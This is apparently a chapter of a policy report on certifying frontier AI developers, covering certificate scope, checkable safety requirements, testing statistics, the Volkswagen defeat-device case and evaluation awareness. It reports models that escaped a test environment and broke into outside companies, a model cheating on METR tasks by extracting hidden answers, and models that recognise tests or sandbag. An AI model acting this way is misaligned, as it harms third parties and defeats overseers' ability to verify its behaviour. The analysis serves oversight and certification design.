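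Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another, and nobody noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the FRONTIER Act, cite the story to argue for outside verification, but they credit both companies for coming forward.

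A certificate issued only at public release would have missed most of this. OpenAI's unreleased model would not have needed one yet. The released model might have had one, but the tests for it would have covered how the model behaves with customers, and probably not what it does alongside an unreleased model in a test environment. At Anthropic, the problems were a network connection and the failure to notice what followed, and even a perfect test of the model's answers to customers would not have revealed either.

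The laws' definition of "deploy" leaves the same gap. Under SB 53, the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. The exception is sensible because outside testers need access before release. But it means a contractor can run a dangerous model, with real tools and possibly a real internet connection, before any duty tied to deployment applies.

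Duties about "internal use" might fill the gap, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill defines the term, so a developer could argue that it is only testing a model and not yet using it. The federal bill's emergency powers avoid this argument because they explicitly cover development as well as deployment and internal use. A certificate should explicitly cover all three, and testing too.

Incident reporting would have been of limited help. California and Illinois count loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so neither state would have required a report of break-ins like these unless the models had also deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the condition about death or injury, but its 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer has learned enough to believe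 that an incident has happened, and Anthropic did not learn of its models' break-ins for months.

For these reasons, the main certificate should probably cover the organisation and have a precise written scope. The scope would name the companies in the group, the sites and contractors that handle frontier models, and the stages covered, from training through testing and internal use to release. It would also list anything the examiner had left out. An attached schedule could list individual model versions, so that customers could see which ones the examiner had tested.

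A wider scope might have led to a better result in July, but would not have guaranteed one. An examiner can try to reach the internet from inside a test environment and check whether anybody reads the records of what the models did there. At Anthropic, those two checks might have prevented the break-ins or revealed them much sooner. But no examiner could have put an unknown software flaw on a checklist, and a contractor can connect the wrong cable the day after an inspection.

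## Turning safety duties into requirements that can be checked

A written scope defines what a certifier will examine, but not what counts as compliance. Most laws on frontier AI are vague about that. They require developers to manage catastrophic risk or to protect their models adequately, and two competent examiners could see the same things at the same company and disagree about whether it had complied.

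### From a duty to a pass criterion

To make a duty checkable, somebody has to decide what the developer must do, what evidence will show that it was done, and what result counts as a pass. For the duty to protect model weights from theft, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, first describes the attackers developers must plan for. At a minimum, these are insiders and an outside group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack and no initial access to the company.

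The chapter then lists objectives, each with a default way of meeting it. One objective is to prevent unnecessary access to unreleased weights. By default, the developer authorises only the people and software that need access, enforces this with multi-factor authentication and reviews the permissions at least every six months. A certifier can ask for the records of the last two reviews. The developer may use another method if it achieves the same objective, much as a plug examiner may approve an unconventional design.

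A company could meet a checkable requirement, such as reviewing its permissions on time, and still lose its model weights to ten good hackers who found a route that nobody had listed. To test the defences as a whole, the certifier would have to hire a similarly skilled team to attack them.

The method fails when a duty depends on a judgement that nobody has made. The chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning against people trying to get round them, but does not specify how much pressure or what is sufficient. The drafters left out numbers deliberately. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and stated that readers should not expect any in the final version. The drafters tightened the reporting duties instead, so a developer has to explain its safeguards in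 some detail but does not have to meet a numerical target.

### Process, performance and outcome

Requirements differ in how much a certifier can verify. A *process* requirement prescribes steps. The EU code, for example, says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a model's risks. A certifier can check the duration from contracts and logs, but that doesn't show whether the evaluation was useful.

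A *performance* requirement specifies how something must behave under stated conditions, such as how often a safeguard must block a certain kind of request. The certifier can test this and repeat the test. The result holds for the conditions tested, and working out how far it extends beyond them is partly a statistical problem.

An *outcome* requirement limits harm in the world. Illinois defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, namely death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody can verify before release that a model will never contribute to such an incident. A year without one after release is also weak evidence of safety, because disasters on this scale should be rare even when safeguards are poor. A certifier can at most examine the developer's risk estimate and the assumptions behind it. The EU code requires an estimate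 of the probability and severity of harm, but accepts a rating as loose as "moderate".

The requirements that are easiest to verify tend to reveal the least about harm. Certifiers still face pressure to focus on whether procedures were followed, particularly if a developer might challenge their findings in court, because a finding that a record is missing is much easier to defend than a judgement about risk.

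### Adherence and adequacy

Under the EU code, developers must assess their safety frameworks at least once a year while a model is on the market. They must assess both adherence, which is whether they follow the framework, and adequacy, which is whether following it would keep the risk acceptable. For adequacy, they must consider whether the framework suits the risks of their models, given how they expect to develop and use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, they must record every departure from the framework and the reason for it.

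A developer can comply with its own safety framework and still have weaker safeguards than a developer that deviates from a stricter one. Suppose one company's framework requires strong safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks that would each take an expert eight hours. A rival's framework requires them only once a model can shut down a national electricity grid unaided. Both companies now have a model that meets the first company's threshold. The first company adds its safeguards but finishes one required test a month late, so its auditor may have to report a deviation. The rival adds no safeguards because its framework does not yet require any, and its auditor has nothing to report.

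### What the Illinois auditor must conclude

SB 315, which the Illinois General Assembly passed, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risks from internal use. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

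The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act. The audit requirement in the act is narrower, since the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections.

The framework section requires a developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use. The act does not specify how low the thresholds must be or how strong the safeguards must be. The rival in the example has described an approach to thresholds and followed it, so it would probably meet this requirement.

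An auditor could find some support in the act's text for going further. The act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document that mitigated nothing might not count as one. The framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, and the act separately forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These provisions would help an auditor challenge a sham framework much more than one whose limits are real but too weak.

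Cooley describes AI audits as verifying the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards, but the act does not list such a finding among the required contents of the audit report. The act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but does not expressly mention running the model. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act leaves "internal controls" undefined and gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials therefore might not see an auditor's opinion on the adequacy of the safeguards, even if the auditor volunteered one.

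The audit could also make frameworks weaker. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations, and a framework that promises less is harder to break. Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes this argument about New York's law, which also penalises developers for departing from their own frameworks. Cooley warns that audit reports may expose gaps between a company's policies and its practice, which may become evidence in litigation, so a cautious lawyer would presumably advise a client to promise only what it is sure to do.

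Publicity, however, gives developers a reason not to weaken their frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so customers and journalists can see when it lowers its standards. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped safety promises within two years, which suggests that this pressure is weak. ARI campaigns for stricter federal rules, so it is not neutral, but if the claim is even roughly right, developers will weaken their frameworks when following them becomes expensive.

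Auditing whether a company follows its safety framework is still worthwhile, because even a strict framework protects nobody if the company ignores it. In California and New York, developers need only describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but it was dropped in negotiations under heavy industry influence.

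Besides checking adherence to the framework, Schwab wants outside assessors to repeat the developer's measurements of what its models can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. She admits that no authoritative standard for adequacy exists, but thinks lawmakers should require the assessment first and let regulators write minimum criteria afterwards. That order seems right, because if the law waits for agreed criteria, nobody has much reason to agree on them.

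### The European route

The EU asks developers more directly whether their safety measures are adequate, but lets them judge this themselves. The AI Act places four extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists them as evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing; assessing and mitigating systemic risks; dealing with serious incidents; and ensuring adequate cybersecurity.

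Under the EU AI Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities start by assuming it has met the legal duty. Following the code gives no such presumption. Under Article 55, a provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

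Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40*, the presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard covers the duty, for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. But if a standard covered risk mitigation and consisted mainly of process requirements, a provider that completed the process would be presumed to have mitigated the risk. The standards committee would then have decided what counts as adequate mitigation, perhaps without discussing it in those terms. Under *Article 41*, the Commission can instead adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

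The code goes further than the Illinois act because a developer that signs it must define what level of risk is acceptable. For each main risk, the developer must set measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its current model has not reached. It also adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people may defeat. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, along with a detailed justification for each model it releases.

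Outsiders supply some of the evidence. Before release, independent external evaluators must test the model as well as the developer's own staff, with adequate time, computing power and access. The developer can do without them in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.
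- The developer searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a further source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarity exemption applies. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rights are useful, but they don't let the evaluators decide whether the model may go on sale.

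Under EU law, before a company may sell certain high-risk biometric systems, including some that recognise emotions, an outside body must assess its technical documentation and quality management and, where applicable, the system's data and capabilities. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. Under these rules, an emotion-recognition camera may need an outside certificate, but the most capable general-purpose model does not. One reason may be that an examiner can judge the camera against its stated purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the EU's drafters had no agreed test to give a certifier.

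### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Developers can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate means that a certifier found a working system for assigning responsibility for the company's AI, assessing the risks, reviewing the company's own performance and correcting problems. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

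The standard lets the company set its own risk criteria, so the certificate is mostly evidence of adherence. As with other management-system standards, the certificate does not show that any product is safe. It also does not show that the company's limits on risk are strict, since a developer could be certified with the electricity-grid threshold from the earlier example.

BSI certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and in October 2026 it added separate assessments for the risk management of individual AI products and for the performance of applications built on language models. The performance tests cover properties such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity, none of which shows whether a model could help somebody attack a hospital's computers. Biometric Update warns that a voluntary certificate does not replace the outside assessment that the AI Act requires for some systems.

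### One duty rewritten

Suppose a law requires developers to "mitigate serious cyber misuse". The table lists four requirements that could replace this duty and that a certifier could check. The eight-hour threshold and the identity checks come from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The 20 days come from the EU code. The other numbers are illustrations.

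| Requirement | Evidence and pass criterion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Measure hacking ability before release | Outside evaluators test the model with its safeguards off. If it solves at least half of the tasks that take a typical expert eight hours, the other three requirements apply. | Help for unskilled attackers, which may be dangerous in a less capable model |
| Block help with attacks | A hired team spends 20 working days trying to get working attack tools for 50 set tasks. The developer passes if the team succeeds on no more than one. | Attackers who have more time, or who split an attack into harmless-looking requests |
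| Verify who uses advanced hacking functions | The certifier applies under 40 false identities and reads 200 customer files. The developer passes if it rejects every false applicant and has proof of identity in every file. | Misuse by genuine customers, and stolen accounts |
| Detect and stop misuse | The certifier stages 30 unannounced simulated attacks. The developer passes if it suspends at least 27 of the accounts within 24 hours. | Damage done before the suspension, and anyone running a stolen copy of the weights |

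METR chose the eight-hour mark as a proxy for a model's ability to carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to hire human experts, which nobody can measure directly. It warns that the safeguards in its example may not be sufficient for the risk, and it does not recommend the document as a good framework. METR also calls for security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Adding that as a fifth requirement here would partly close the last gap in the table.

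The rewritten requirement leaves out the word "serious", so a test task counts the same whether it simulates a games server or a water company. A developer could also pass by having its model refuse every question about computer security, which would deny help to network defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. The certifier would need a second set of tests, made up of legitimate requests that the model must answer.

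All four requirements concern people who misuse a model. They would not have covered the break-ins of July 2026, when models under test attacked outside companies without anyone asking them to. The EU code treats loss of control and cyber offence as separate risks, and a standard would need separate requirements for loss of control.

A developer that passed could truthfully say it had met four requirements. Someone would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable before the developer could claim to have mitigated serious cyber misuse. A scheme should require the certifier to record that judgement, with reasons, separately from the test results so that readers do not mistake it for a measurement.

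### Fixed numbers or flexible words

Many researchers and developers would object that the science is too young for a table like this. A committee might fix the eight-hour threshold just as better evaluations made it obsolete, and developers would keep preparing for the old test because the certificate depended on it. The EU has already had this problem with a fixed threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the AI Act's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

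Vague standards avoid this problem, but someone has to interpret them, usually the developer. The EU code's glossary defines "best practice" as what the providers of these models accept as best. With 5 to 15 providers, the regulated firms would largely set their own benchmark. The code often requires the "state of the art" instead, which it defines as going beyond best practice, but the developer is the first to judge what that is. Illinois refers to "industry-consensus best practices" without defining them.

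The objection is strongest against requiring a single method of testing. It is much weaker against minimum levels of protection, because a developer that has to keep false applicants out can still invent a better way to do it. It is also weaker for access controls, record-keeping and identity checks, which are established enough for a standard to be specific about them now. Tests of what a model can do are changing fast, so their thresholds belong in a schedule that someone other than the developers revises often.

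The chairs proposed something similar for the whole code, with regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is probably too long for a capability threshold. It would be safer to give each threshold an expiry date and, until then, let a developer use a different test if it could show the certifier that that test was at least as demanding. The developer would then bear the burden of the uncertainty, which is reasonable because it knows the model best and chooses when to release it.

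## Testing models whose workings cannot be read

A pass mark such as "no more than one success in 50 attack tasks" supports a much weaker conclusion than a measurement of a plug's pins, even though it looks as definite. Examiners can combine a plug's test results with knowledge of how plugs work, but they have little besides the test results when they assess a model.

### Why a plug needs so few tests

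A few test results can stand for many when somebody understands the mechanism behind them. If a sample plug stays cool while carrying a heavy current, the examiner can conclude that it will stay cool at every lighter one, because a smaller current produces less heat. Similarly, when a bank's interface written to a specification refuses a used authorisation code, an engineer can find the instructions that refuse it and confirm that they apply to every used code.

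Nobody understands a language model well enough to predict from one refusal how it will respond to other versions of the same request. If a model refuses to write malicious software, the examiner still has to try the request in Portuguese, try it again split across twenty messages, and then estimate how often the model would comply with untried versions.

This is a reason to place safety requirements, where possible, on the ordinary software around the model. For example, an examiner can read and test the rule that keeps a test computer off the internet. Such a rule can still fail, and the models that escaped at OpenAI in July 2026 did so through a flaw in ordinary software.

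### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and testers pick *n* requests at random from those that people will make. The chance that the model handles all of them correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

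The last column below assumes that people use the model 100 million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the clean record cannot show that. Whether 1,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on how much harm they do, which could range from the nuisance of badly converted recipes to a catastrophe if the model gives usable advice on making a biological weapon.

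The same arithmetic applies to the illustrative requirements for cyber misuse in the previous section. A developer could pass with one successful attack in 50 tasks, but the true success rate could be as high as about 9%. If it rejected all 40 false identities, it might still accept up to 7% of false applicants. If it caught 27 of 30 simulated attacks, it might be missing as many as 24% of real ones.

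More trials would tighten these bounds, but some trials are slow. The hired team in that example needed 20 working days for 50 tasks, so at the same pace 300,000 tasks would take it about 480 years. Automated tests with short questions are much faster, but a person or program still has to judge whether each answer is a failure, and a program that misses half the failures doubles the bound.

### When the arithmetic fails

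The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Testers rarely write 300,000 different requests. They might write 3,000 and have software produce 100 versions of each. If all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the testers effectively have 3,000 trials and a bound of only 1 in 1,000. Even if the correlation between results within each group of 100 is only 0.1, the usual correction in survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. That leaves about 27,500 effective trials and a bound of roughly 1 in 9,000, eleven times weaker than the 1 in 100,000 that 300,000 independent trials would give.

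The rule also assumes that requests arrive more or less at random, but attackers choose theirs. If only one wording in a billion gets round a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices and closes the account first. For deliberate misuse, a failure rate is therefore less informative than how much skill, time and money a successful attack takes.

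Tests of what a model *can* do may also underestimate it. A model that fails 500 hacking tasks may have failed only because the testers' instructions and tools were poor. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, may take better instructions, extra software or more computing time. Running more trials doesn't make up for weak elicitation, because every trial shares the weakness. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

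All of this still depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. Car regulators once assumed this of diesel engines, but some engines had been programmed to emit less pollution during tests.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice, manufacturers submitted results from a published test, and described and justified any device that altered the emissions controls. The EPA and California's regulator issued their certificates based on what Volkswagen's employees told them.

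In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers concluded that they could not design a diesel engine that met strict new American limits on nitrogen oxide (NOx) pollution and also attracted enough buyers. They knew that regulators would test the cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place, using fixed, published driving patterns. They wrote software that detected those patterns. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software's inputs included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

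Software in Volkswagen cars ran them in a mode that met emissions limits during tests, then switched to a mode with much weaker emissions controls on the road. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard and about 590,000 cars sold in the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites reports of 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap without seeing the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired them to fit three diesel cars with portable instruments and drive the cars around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx on the road and another 5 to 20 times. In the certification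 test, on California's dynamometer, both cars had emitted about half the permitted amount or less. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the cars' emissions, since cold engines usually emit more.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies those two cars as Volkswagens. The third car mostly met the standard but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they tested. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015, sixteen months after their report and about nine years after the engineers began work on the software.

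### How the tests changed

A week after the notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software, which American law calls a defeat device. In Europe, new models have had to pass a test on real roads as well as an improved laboratory test since September 2017, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). Under a 2018 regulation, governments and the European Commission must also test cars already in use and check them for defeat devices.

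Regulators limited a new diesel car to 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory, but at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, in the road test. They later reduced the multiplier to 1.43 and, in September 2023, to 1.1. The Joint Research Centre attributes this tolerance to uncertainty in the portable instruments and the test procedure. An AI scheme could also start with wide margins, provided it set dates for narrowing them.

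The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015. All of the roughly 90 approved under the new rules met the road limits, while most of the older diesels emitted far more than their laboratory limits. The Commission designed the rules, but the Centre tested old and new cars the same way. The new test covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a car may still pollute more outside that range.

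The European problem went well beyond Volkswagen. An ICCT white paper compiled road results for 541 European diesel cars and found that those approved under the Euro 5 standard averaged 4.1 times the limit. Some of these cars may have had no cheating software. A car designed to pass a narrow laboratory test can pollute on the road even if nobody intends to deceive. Similarly, a developer that trains and adjusts a model until it scores well on a familiar set of safety tests can end up with one that is unsafe in use.

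### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently under test. An AI model might come to do the same without anyone at the developer intending it, if it learned in training both to tell tests from real use and to act differently in the two. Some models can already tell tests from real use.

By 2025, researchers had found signs that some models could recognise when they were being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) summarises findings that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked unprompted that it might be under test, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often worked out what a test of its behaviour was meant to measure.

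In a later, larger measurement, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 conversations, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated an evaluation as more test-like than a real conversation when the two were compared. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

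These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they think about it unasked or behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues also warn that a model might answer their questions dishonestly, and that public collections of conversations may not resemble a developer's real traffic. Questions that worked well with one model sometimes did little better than chance with another, so a certifier would need to choose the questions separately for each model.

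*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developer intends. The model had mentioned being under test so often that the evaluator did not trust the results. A certifier in that position should also refuse to certify the model, even though the model has not formally failed any test.

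Road testing has no exact equivalent for a model. A portable instrument measures NOx directly, but no instrument measures harm from an answer, and before release there is no real use to observe. OpenAI researchers have proposed a partial substitute in which the examiner takes a real conversation with an earlier model, deletes the last answer and has the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the style of the earlier model affects how much the conversation looks like a test, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested. Replaying conversations is also harder for agents, which act on real files and accounts, because the examiner must either simulate those or give an untested model access to them.

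### METR's three answers

Test results can also depend on how the examiner scores them. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR (2026) reports that the model often cheated, exploiting faults in the test or using methods the instructions had ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way.

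| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate what the model can do, and finding a hidden fault in a test is itself a skill an attacker would value. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

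The result would make a pass mark like the eight-hour threshold for hacking tasks in the previous section hard to apply. If a certifier obtained the same figures on those tasks, the standard method would put the model above the threshold, at 11.3 hours, but the interval would run from well below eight hours to well above it. A standard should therefore specify in advance how to score cheating and which end of the interval to compare with the threshold. For a dangerous ability, the upper end should be used, so that the developer has to apply its safeguards when the measurement is uncertain.

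METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. A non-disclosure agreement also required OpenAI to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked findings that depended on confidential information.

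METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected incidents of misbehaviour inside the company and shared them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A certifier would face the same uncertainty over a clean test record. METR says that resolving this uncertainty requires deep access to the company's internal systems, and that a traditional evaluation before release is not enough.

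### What each kind of access adds

An examiner who can only send queries to a model learns how it answered those queries. The result applies to the version the developer supplied, with its particular instructions, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues note that a small change to any of these, such as giving the model a new tool, can alter the risk even if the weights stay the same. The examiner also needs a version without safeguards, to see how much harm the model could do if somebody defeated them.

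Access to *internals* covers the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a request. An examiner with this access can look for signs that the model is sandbagging or recognizes that it is being tested. The examiner can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seemed missing is easy to bring out.

*Documents* show what the company knew and decided. Useful ones include incident reports, internal risk assessments, records of release decisions and accounts of how the company used its computing power. *Staff* can say whether people follow the written procedures, and interviewing them may give the examiner ideas for tests that nobody had thought to run.

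Documents and interviews might have exposed Volkswagen years earlier. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that a function like this served only to beat the test. Other engineers objected to the software that autumn, and in November a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. But documents and interviews reveal only what people know. If training caused a model to behave differently under test, the developer's staff might not know about it.

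Developers have good reasons to limit access, since an examiner who can copy the weights could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments in which the examiner can run tests but cannot remove sensitive material. Such an environment should also hide the tests from the developer, which could otherwise prepare for them, as Volkswagen did for the published driving patterns. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software of this kind, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

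*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares audits in nine fields, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. It recommends that public bodies take part in evaluations that need access to a model's internals, arguing that this information is too sensitive, and the checks too important for safety, to leave entirely to private auditors. Private firms would do most of the query-based tests, under public supervision. The comparison shows that public bodies tend to be more involved where risks are high and firms are few, but it does not measure whether audits with more public involvement work better.

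Whatever mix a scheme chooses, the scheme contract has to secure the right to it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's findings. The cost estimates are their own and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | The sort of conclusion it allows | What it may miss | Cost |
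|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, a few documents and interviews | In three weeks of tests, the auditor found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internals, extensive documents and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the areas sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
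| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals and the right to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, tamper-evident records, several audit teams, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even on the assumption that it tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

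METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol resembles AAL-1. METR could query two versions of the model and had access to the reasoning the model wrote before answering and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets, and that the top two levels might be feasible in 2027 at the earliest. AAL-3 would require something close to examiners based inside the company.

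An AAL-1 audit seems too weak to support a certificate for a whole organisation. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, as the EPA did with Volkswagen, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call it an audit. An AAL-1 audit could support an entry for one model version, if the entry stated the level and the dates. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, and checks that the model it tested is the one the company has released. AAL-2 seems to be the minimum a certifier should accept for an organisational certificate.

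The levels mainly measure how well an auditor can catch a company's mistakes and deceptions, and less how well anybody can predict the model. An AAL-4 auditor might establish that the company had hidden nothing and still not know how the model would respond to an untested request. Brundage and colleagues partly recognise this at AAL-3, where they list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties. A certificate should therefore list the certifier's confidence in the company's honesty separately from its confidence in the model's behaviour.

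### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. If they fully succeeded, an examiner could treat a model more like a plug and generalise from a few tests by understanding its mechanism. They are far from that, but some of their methods can already help a certifier decide how much to trust a test result.

The simplest is a *probe*. Researchers record a model's activations while it reads prompts from tests and from real use, then fit a simple formula to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* applied probes to six models. In each, the probe at the best-performing layer ranked a test prompt above a real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the models' activations carry information about whether a prompt comes from a test, but not that the information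 affects their answers.

*Steering* can provide evidence about that. Researchers strengthen or suppress the pattern of activations linked to test recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including some by Anthropic, in which steering changed behaviour relevant to safety. A certifier could check its own results by running a safety test normally and then again with the pattern suppressed. If the model behaved worse the second time, the certifier should not rely on the first result until it had checked whether the intervention had simply damaged the model. Suppressing unrelated patterns for comparison would help to distinguish such damage from the effect of test recognition. If nothing changed, a pass would deserve somewhat more confidence, though the certifier might have suppressed only part of the pattern.

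Reading a model's *written reasoning* is easier and needs no access to activations. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Training can also teach a model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, which is why METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on that reasoning. A scheme could reasonably require developers to disclose whether they train on it.

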